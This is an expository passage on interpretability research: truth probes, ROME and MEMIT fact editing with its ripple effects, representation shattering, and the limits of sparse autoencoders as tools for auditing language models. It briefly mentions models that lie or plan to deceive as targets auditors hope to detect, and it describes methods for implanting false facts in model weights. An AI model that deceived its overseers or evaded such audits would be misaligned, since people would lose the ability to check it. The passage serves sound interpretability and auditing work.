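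In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", with high accuracy. None of their sentences contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) reports this result and similar trouble with negation for a method from Burns and colleagues, which looks for readings that are consistent with one another, without needing sentences labelled true or false.

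So the probes had probably found something that merely accompanies truth in simple sentences. Other researchers reported in 2023 that a model's activations do contain a direction for truth. They found that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on another, and that changing activations along this direction can make a model treat false statements as true. But the direction seemed to differ between sentences that say where a city is and sentences that say where it is not.

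Garg compared these later probes with classifiers that use only the letters and words of each statement. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the text classifiers reached 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's success on them proves little. Wording alone does not easily explain the results on translations from Spanish to English. Probes trained on the number statements got 97 per cent of the translations right, while the text classifiers got 49 per cent, no better than guessing. Probes trained on both positive and negative statements about cities scored 96 to 99 per cent on negated translations, where the text classifiers scored 50 per cent.

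This makes a general truth direction more believable than it looked after the first failures, and suggests that negation is less of a problem if the training data include negated statements. But the statements about cities, numbers and translations are all simple and easy to check. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for such statements, "true" is hard to separate from "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Nobody can measure the probe's accuracy on disputed questions, where an auditor would most want to use it.

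Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes of Llama-2-Chat could identify a user's age, gender, education and economic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only the words of the conversation did about equally well, because the researchers had created conversations that revealed these attributes. The network may still represent the attributes, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show that it does.

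### Beliefs that constrain each other

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model ought to know the answer, most of what we read from the representation should be true.
- **Coherence.** The readings should be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability. They should also stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning, and the method should still work on sentences that combine several claims.
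- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the representation in deciding what to write. If editing it from true to false makes the model's answers worse, that is some evidence of use.

Testing whether a model uses a representation of truth is harder than testing whether it uses a representation of an Othello square, because the right effect depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help both a liar and an honest speaker, but lead them to give different answers.

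Coherence makes it harder to check facts one at a time, because changing one probability forces others to change. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author". If the readings are coherent, "Paris is not in France" gets 0.1, and the two original claims joined by "and" get a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. If we reduce the first reading to 0.2, the readings stay coherent only if "Paris is not in France" rises to 0.8 and the joint claim is no higher than 0.2.

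The network would therefore fail the coherence standard if we could change each reading without changing the others. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that a set of isolated, incoherent "beliefs" would not be beliefs, so on their views the network might not have any. The more a network's truth readings resemble beliefs, then, the less independent of one another they can be.

But coherence doesn't rule out independent units. The location of Paris has no bearing on where Proust came from, so the readings for those two facts can vary separately. An auditor could check them and work out what follows for their negations and combinations. In Othello, the basic claims are easy to choose because the board has 64 squares, and their contents and whose turn it is determine the legal moves. Ordinary language has no comparable list of basic claims. Herrmann and Levinstein would want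 "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" to get the same reading, and neither sentence seems more basic than the other.

An auditor can also test a probe for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities the probe assigns to the two should add up to 1. This test can expose a bad probe but can't prove that a probe is good, because a probe that tracks what is true according to a certain novel could also pass.

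### Reading a fact that nothing stores

A probe can read a fact that is not a part of the representation. Suppose three units in a network hold the positions of towns A, B and C along a straight road, at 2, 5 and 9 km. Three linear probes can each subtract one position from another to get the distances from A to B (3 km), B to C (4 km) and A to C (7 km). All three probes are perfectly accurate, but no unit stores a distance.

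An intervention can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a researcher moves the activation one step along the first probe's direction, so that A goes from 2 to 1 and B from 5 to 6. If the network now gives the distance from A to B as 5 km, the researcher may seem to have changed a single stored distance. But the distance from B to C has also fallen to 3 km, and the distance from A to C has risen to 8 km, which a researcher who asked only about A and B would miss. To tell a readable fact from a stored part, a researcher has to check what else the intervention changed.

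Othello-GPT does well on this test, because its predicted moves depend on many squares and nearly all of those moves were correct after the researchers changed one square. But the network may not represent the 64 squares independently. Li and colleagues found that the vectors their probes used for neighbouring squares roughly formed a grid, which could mean that the network also represents the board's layout. This is weak evidence, because a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for an untrained network.

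*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) agrees that separate linear probes can read the board, but argues that squares and colours are distinct concepts which the network combines by something like Smolensky's rule for binding fillers to roles. If each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares had its own direction, the network would need 192 directions. If it reuses its parts, 64 vectors for squares and three for states could be enough.

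On that account, "e4 is mine" is still a claim that can be right or wrong, and researchers can change it without changing the rest of the board. But the network builds it from a part for e4 and a part for "mine", and neither part is true or false by itself. The claim that Greg lives in Italy seems to work the same way. Tulu stores the words with tags, and the claim is formed only when the researchers' program, or a later layer of the network, matches their tags.

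## Can one fact in a network be changed without changing others?

Once Tulu has processed a text about Greg, it no longer needs to represent the claim that he lives in Italy. But a language model can also give the Eiffel Tower's location when its prompt doesn't contain it, so that information has to come from its weights. Chalmers makes a similar distinction for beliefs. A judgement someone is making now would correspond to activations, while a standing belief, which people keep even when asleep, would correspond to weights.

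Researchers can test how a network stores the facts it has learned by trying to change one. If the facts are stored like sentences in a list, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. If they are stored like places on a map, changing one should either change related facts too, as moving town C changed three distances at once, or damage the layout. Flipping a square in Othello-GPT didn't test this, because it changed the network's record of one game, not a fact it had learned.

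### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation.
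2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carries information that the model needs for this fact. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the restored run. The noise lowered the probability by 0.5, and restoring the activation raised it by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is the activation's indirect effect.

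Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward part's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to where the model uses them.

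### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is an editing method developed to test this conclusion. It changes one weight matrix in one middle feed-forward layer and treats that matrix as a lookup table. The matrix's input, called the key, is a vector that identifies the subject, and its output, called the value, is a vector with information about the subject.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers first get its key by averaging the layer's activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". They then search for a value that makes the model answer "Rome" but hardly changes how it completes "Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, they change the matrix *W* so that it returns the new value for this key:

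new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Here *k* is the key, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the one *W* currently returns. *C* summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other entries.

A toy version without *C* shows how editing one fact can change another. Suppose the layer returns one number, positive for Paris and negative for Rome, and its weights are (1, −1). The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), the Colosseum (0, 1) and the Louvre (0.8, 0.2), so the layer returns 1, −1 and 0.6. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the edit changes the weights to (−1, −1), which lowers its value to −1. The Colosseum's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so its value stays at −1. But the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so its value falls from 0.6 to −1 and the edit moves it to Rome too.

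In GPT-2 XL, ROME mostly avoided this. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts and compared it with ordinary further training of one layer:

| | New answer beats the true one | The same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-J, a larger model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They report that when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model answered as if the tower were in Rome. From these results alone, facts seem to be much like separate entries in a list.

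### Asking the question another way

The edit depends on whether the prompt names the subject. In informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, *But is it really in Rome?* found that the edited model wrote about the Eiffel Tower in Rome only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Asked about a famous sight in Rome, it wrote about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact with the Space Needle first, so changing both takes two edits.

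Some edits also failed to carry over when the prompt described the subject differently. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Another edit, which made cheese come from something other than milk, did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese. A French speaker who changed their mind about cheese would have changed it about fromage too. The edit sometimes did affect "cheddar" and "gouda", but the results varied with the prompt.

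A successful edit also may not reveal where the model had stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results hardly predict which layers are good to edit. Editing a layer can apparently override a fact even if that layer played little part in recalling it. ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence for separate storage than it first seemed.

### Ripple effects

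If Prince gets a new sibling, several other facts have to change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and built a test for them. One of their examples makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, and checks six things:

- Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
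- The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has the new sibling too.
- So does Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
- Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The average scores of three editing methods, including ROME, ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across models. The methods scored at least 86.8 per cent when a question used another name for the subject. But ROME on GPT-2 got only 26.5 per cent of the logical consequences right, such as Carminowe having Prince as a sibling. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 per cent of them right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which probably have more related facts to update.

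ROME also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. After an edit to GPT-2, only 37.6 per cent of the unrelated facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's mother is, were still right. This is much worse than the 75.4 per cent for similar subjects in the earlier test, but that test was easier because the true answer only had to be more likely than the new one. The way ROME works may also explain some of the difference. ROME replaces the whole value that the layer returns at the end of "Prince". At that point the model hasn't yet processed the words that show whether the question is about his sister or his mother, so the value may contain many facts about him. If so, the natural unit at this point in the network is closer to a set of facts about a subject than to a single fact.

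The models were much better at drawing consequences from a new fact when it was in the prompt than when ROME edited it into their weights. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. So ROME's failures don't mean that these models couldn't work out what followed from the new fact.

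These results are for models and methods from 2023 or earlier, and newer methods take more account of related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats an edit as a problem involving a whole neighbourhood of facts. It cites other recent methods that spread an edit along chains of logical rules or resolve conflicts between several edits to one subject, as well as work by Baser and colleagues (2026), who try to predict ripple effects from how entangled the representations are. The low scores from 2023 are weak evidence about how well these newer methods work, but the change of approach suggests that replacing a single association wasn't enough.

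### Breaking a ring

Nobody has a complete list of what a real model knows, so it is hard to say how far an edit should spread through its knowledge. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this problem by making up all the facts. They placed the same 2,048 entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each ring had eight relations, such as "next clockwise" and "three places anticlockwise". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations, then used ROME to change single facts.

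Before any edits, the model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on facts that were missing from its training data but followed from others in it. For example, if B is next clockwise after A, then A is next anticlockwise after B. Its activations also formed rings in the right order. So this model had something like a map, rather than just a list of facts it had seen.

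Nishi and colleagues then replaced an entity's true neighbour with one that was one, two, three or four places away from it on the ring. To measure the damage, they compared the distances between the activations of all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

*R* = ‖*D*_after − *D*_before‖ ÷ ‖*D*_before‖

*D* is the table of distances, and the double bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If nothing moves, *R* is 0. For the map of four towns, the original distances give 10 and the changes from moving C give about 3.9, so *R* is about 0.39.

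Distortion increased with the distance of the edit, most sharply between one place and two. It was about 12 times as large for edits of two places as for edits of one, 15 times as large for three and 16 times as large for four. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Recall fell by roughly 2 percentage points after edits of one place and by more than 65 after edits of two. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes reduced recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy.

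Some of this damage may have been unavoidable. Each edit changed one fact but left the other relations on the ring as they were, and no ring could fit both the new fact and the old relations. But the other two rings had their own orders and didn't have to change, and they were distorted about as much as the edited one.

The network's small size may explain this. Its activations had only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so many of the keys must have overlapped, as the Eiffel Tower's and the Louvre's did in the toy example. Nishi and colleagues also blame overlapping storage. Larger models have more dimensions, but they also have far more facts to store.

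To see whether the same thing happens in a real language model, they edited facts about the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For example, they changed the model's answer for the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. They made 36 such edits for each size of error, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once. The larger the error, the more the model's ring of months lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The number of edits was the same for each size of error, so it can't explain the difference.

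### What should an edit change?

A low score for ripple effects is informative only if we know what the right result would have been. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't know this. Suppose you edit a model to make Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. The edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Similarly, if the moon were made of cheese, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and NASA would have lied about it.

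The same problem arises when an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit leaves open whether workers moved the tower or built it there in the first place, so it is unclear what should now stand in its place in Paris. A person who heard the news could ask whoever told them, but an editing method usually gets only a prompt and a new answer.

Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial case in which the right response is known. They trained a language model on sentences about people and places in which some facts made others more likely, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, to the same sentences. If an edit changes where someone studied to a school of architecture, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that they are now an architect.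 The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, so unclear questions can't explain all the failures.

Hase and colleagues give three possible causes for such failures. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may have no single set of beliefs and instead imitate the various people who wrote its training text. In the last case, an edit might change what the model writes when it imitates one kind of writer but not another.

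### Maps, copies or crude tools

Evidence from editing can be read in three ways, which predict different things.

**Map-like storage.** If related facts share one layout, a successful edit should change them together, and an edit that doesn't fit the layout should damage it. Nishi's ring results support the second prediction, particularly since larger displacements did more damage. But if "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome has the Eiffel Tower" both came from one map, an edit could not change the first and leave the second unchanged. The damage to unrelated rings also doesn't fit map-like storage, unless all three rings count as one map.

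**Many copies of sentence-like facts.** A network might store the same fact separately for each direction and each common way of describing the subject. An edit would then change one copy, and the old answer would come back whenever a question used another. This fits the Eiffel Tower and Danielle Darrieux well. It also predicts that facts nobody edited should survive, and most of the unrelated facts about the same subject in GPT-2 didn't. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models, only 20 to 27 per cent were cases where the model gave the old answer. The rest were wrong answers, irrelevant text or replies such as "unknown". (Some of the questions were about facts that should not have changed, where the old answer would have been right, so this share may be too low for the others.)

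**The editing tools may be too crude.** The facts may be separable by a method that researchers haven't found. If so, damage should depend more on the editing method and on which keys overlap than on which facts are related. The unrelated rings support this, and so does *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), which traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between facts in activation space. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) finds that ROME leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, which researchers can use to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact. So ROME may not store a fact the way training does. The weakness of this explanation is that any failed edit can be blamed on the method. It would be more convincing if a better method changed facts cleanly in the same model where ROME had failed.

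A combination of causes seems most likely. Crude editing tools best explain the damage to unrelated facts, and separate copies of a fact explain why the old answer survives when the question is reversed. There is good evidence of a shared layout for rings and months, but much less for facts such as where a tower is or who someone's siblings are.

A fairer test of map-like storage would make a change that the map allows, such as swapping two entities that are far apart on one of Nishi's rings. Each entity is the subject of eight facts about that ring and the answer to eight others, so the swap changes 32 facts but leaves the ring as consistent as before. If the network derives all these facts from the entities' positions, exchanging the two positions should be enough to change all 32, whereas if it stores the facts separately, most of them would need their own edits.

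Even if related facts did change together, the network might not have a map. A rational person who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will also conclude that it is in Italy, even if their beliefs are a list of sentences. A network could do the same by storing "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" separately and combining them only when someone asks for the country. The edit would seem to have spread, although only one stored fact had changed. Something similar probably happened when a new fact in the prompt changed the models' other answers, since the weights stayed the same.

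## Do the tools that divide networks into parts find natural units?

To train a probe or edit a fact, researchers must first choose which fact to look for or change. They have also built tools that are meant to find a network's parts without that choice. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary. If the dictionary's entries were the network's real parts, an auditor could check them one by one.

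### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and gives every dictionary entry a strength:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

The function σ allows no negative strengths and turns most of them into zero. The decoder has a direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's strength and adds up the results:

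*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

Training adjusts the numbers in *W*ₑ, *W*_d, *b*ₑ and *b*_d to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction *x̂* is from the original activation. *S*(*f*) is a penalty for using many entries, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of active entries.

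As a side effect, the penalty can merge separate features into one dictionary entry. In the toy weather network, the activation for the melting tar was (3, 1), which is 3 along the temperature direction and −1 along the wind direction. Strengths can't be negative, so suppose the dictionary has one entry for "hot" and another for "calm", which points the opposite way from wind. "Hot" at strength 3 and "calm" at strength 1 reproduce (3, 1) exactly, with a penalty of 4. A single entry for "hot and calm", pointing straight at (3, 1), also reproduces it exactly, with a penalty of only about 3.2. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours the merged entry, even if the network itself represents temperature and wind separately.

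### Small dictionaries miss things and large ones merge them

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of units that don't break into smaller ones. They studied eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

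Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting single entries from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so it had missed some information altogether, not just represented it roughly.

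Other entries in the larger dictionaries did have counterparts, but some had several, as an entry for "hot and calm" would resemble those for both "hot" and "calm". Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six entries, for three colours and three shapes, needs two entries to describe each image. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one per image. A large dictionary can therefore reduce its penalty by learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

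To see whether real entries are combinations of this kind, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The first had 49,152 entries and the second 2,304, of which about four were active for each entry of the first. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into these parts:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

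The parts closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The breakdown of the Einstein direction is less complete than it looks, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the first one's directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and some of what distinguishes the two men may be in the unexplained 45 per cent. The list also mixes facts about Einstein with a fact about how his name is spelled. Something can also have parts and still be a real unit, like a phrase in a sentence.

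Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible entries. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. This advice helps someone looking for one particular thing, such as whether a review is positive, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know everything a network represents, because that task doesn't favour any size.

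### Different seeds and random directions

An autoencoder's dictionary starts as random numbers set by a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. This is a problem for any claim that these features are the network's own parts, since the network being studied is the same each time.

The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared agreed better than this suggests. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost never reach. But two directions 45 degrees apart also pass this test, so in the toy network a direction halfway between temperature and wind would count as a match for either.

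Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, in a space of only 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of entries and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, one kind, called TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations.

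Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When the artificial features did too, all four kinds explained 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An auditor may care most about a rare feature, such as a plan to deceive that appears in one conversation in a million.

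Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that could learn very little. In some of these the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In others the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. These are the scores that Korznikov and colleagues emphasise:

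| Test | Full training | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A language model can describe what activates an entry | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single entry identifies a concept, such as a positive review | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| An edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test comes closest to measuring whether the parts are independent. A successful edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about which language people speak there as French. A nearly random dictionary did as well on this test as a trained one.

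Training can still change "nearly random" directions substantially, however. A direction of length 1 can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 in the direction training moves it. When the directions couldn't move at all, the scores were clearly lower, at 0.58 for variation explained and 0.57 to 0.62 for editing, so trained dictionaries probably do capture something. But the usual tests can't show whether a division comes from the network or depends heavily on the seed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders as such.

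### What an inactive entry means

Suppose an auditor finds an entry that responds to harmful requests. If it is active, the network has probably registered a harmful request. If it is inactive, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether there was no harmful request or the entry failed to respond to one.

Chanin and colleagues described one reason an entry may stay inactive, called feature absorption. If a dictionary has entries for both "maths" and "algebra", a text about algebra could activate both. The penalty is lower if only "algebra" is active, so training makes the "maths" entry respond to all mathematics except algebra. A person who looks at the texts that activate it sees only mathematics and cannot tell that algebra is missing.

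Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in a dictionary of a million entries for Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model examples of text that activated an entry, asked it for ten similar texts, and checked whether these activated the entry too. Among 1,347 entries that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples.

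Most of the entries passed, but the researchers had already excluded nearly four fifths of their sample, mostly because those entries were too rare or didn't respond to short extracts. Entries in larger dictionaries also responded less reliably on average. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer things, but an inactive entry in it is weaker evidence that what the entry represents is absent.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five conditions for a good dictionary:

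- No two entries stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has an entry.
- Each entry stands for only one concept.
- Every entry is active on some input.
- Only a few entries are active at a time.

Zhang and Wang call entries that meet these conditions atomic interpretable units. "Atomic" means that an explanation stops at these units, though something smaller may exist. The conditions assume a list of concepts at some chosen level of detail, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a full list for a language model. None of the conditions concerns whether an entry can be true or false.

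Researchers tested more than 600 autoencoders and ranked the entries by dominance, which is an entry's average share of the total strength. For a sample of entries, one language model described what activates the entry, and another used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate it. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The second model got it right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it, but one would have hoped for better results on the dominant entries, since they matter most to any explanation.

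The dominant entries also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times as many as the average entry. In a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M, one entry responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active at 316 places in the test text, the second at 57, and both at only seven. But their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim". Zhang and Wang call this sharding. An auditor who studied only one of the two entries would miss the places where only the other was active.

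### A curve cut into tiles

All these problems arise even if the network represents things as separate directions. When it represents a quantity as a point on a curve, there are no right entries for a dictionary to contain.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and the autoencoder can use only one entry at a time. If it has eight evenly spaced entries, each covers three hours. A time halfway between two entries is 22.5 degrees from the nearest, so the best reconstruction is off by sin 22.5°, or about 0.38. With 24 entries the largest error falls to 0.13, and with 96 to 0.03. Adding entries always reduces the largest error, and no particular number of entries is the right one. Shifting every entry 20 minutes later changes which part of the day each one covers but leaves the largest error the same.

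This is an example of the jigsaw argument. An entry for "between three and six o'clock" is assessable, since it would be wrong at noon. But it isn't independent, because only one entry can be active at a time, so turning it on means turning another off. It isn't privileged either, because the boundaries could have been anywhere. If the autoencoder can use two entries at once, four are enough for the whole circle, since any point between two neighbouring directions is a weighted sum of the two. So even the number of entries depends on the penalty rather than the network.

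A dictionary with room for ten entries on the line-length curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to divide counts of 1 to 150 characters into ten ranges. It would probably make the ranges narrower around the line lengths most common in its training text. An entry for "41 to 48 characters" would then reflect how people format text more than any division in the network.

Engels and colleagues found a group of entries in a GPT-2 dictionary that, as Leask and colleagues mention, together reproduce the cycle of weekdays. No single entry contains this ring, so a researcher has to discover which entries belong together. But if the ring in a model consists of seven clusters, as it seems to in Llama 3.1 8B, then an entry for each day is a good division. A researcher can't tell from the dictionary alone whether its entries split up a single ring or match separate clusters. Researchers have also seen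 an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split in a larger dictionary into entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Those boundaries are sensible, unlike one at a line length of 48 characters, but both kinds of split look like progress towards finer detail.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope for a complete dictionary depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network uses is a direction (the strong linear representation hypothesis), and each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and people could make sure the network was safe by checking each entry.

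Critics doubt that there is a natural list of simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is simple or a combination of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is any simpler. Making the dictionary larger doesn't answer this, because a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every training text, which would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it.

Some of a network's variables may also have no meaning on their own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have one too. The texts on which the counter stood at seven would probably have nothing in common, so a researcher would have to know what the rest of the network does with the counter to understand it.

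The most serious objection is that a system can know things without representing them anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. He argued that some knowledge must be tacit, because a system that looked up the rule for how knights move would still need to know how to apply it, and looking that up would raise the same problem again. AlphaZero, a chess program, chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because of what happened across thousands of searched positions. The preference must be represented somewhere before the program moves, but the reasons for it may not be. Similarly, a bacterium is good at reproducing although nothing inside it represents that goal.

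Li and colleagues' definition of a world model would exclude tacit knowledge, because no simple function of the activations would recover it. A complete audit of a network's world model could therefore miss tacit knowledge.

One reply from defenders of the hypothesis is that the directions exist but people don't understand all of them. This is hard to test, because a direction that nobody understands looks much like a failure of the method. Accepting it also means giving up the readable catalogue that made the hypothesis attractive. Another reply is to count circles and other shapes as features. That accounts for the weekdays, but a hypothesis that can be extended to fit any new shape doesn't predict much.

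A better reply is that the simplest way for a layer to make a yes-or-no decision is with a flat boundary, and every flat boundary has a direction at right angles to it. So we should expect directions for whatever a network makes such decisions about, though not necessarily for quantities like the time of day. Defenders can also point out that a language model has no built-in search like AlphaZero's, so the chess example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible.

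The dictionary's purpose also matters. An entry that becomes active when a model lies is worth finding even if the dictionary is incomplete and misses other lies, and the weak hypothesis is enough for that. But if the goal is to guarantee that a network contains nothing dangerous, the critics seem to be right, and the experiments with stitching and artificial features support them.

### Whole curves as units

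One alternative is to treat a whole curve or subspace as the unit. This assumes that a network's parts are variables, such as line length, rather than particular values of those variables. An auditor of Haiku would then check one item instead of a row of tiles that each cover some of the values. The auditor could also measure the size of an error, since a count of 42 for a 40-character line is off by two.

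But there has to be a rule for splitting units, because otherwise the whole activation space could count as one. Engels and colleagues' test splits any feature whose pieces are statistically independent or never active together. On a strict reading, it would keep a town's latitude and longitude together, because they aren't independent. For example, nearly all the towns at 50 degrees south are in South America. This seems sensible, because it makes a place's position the unit.

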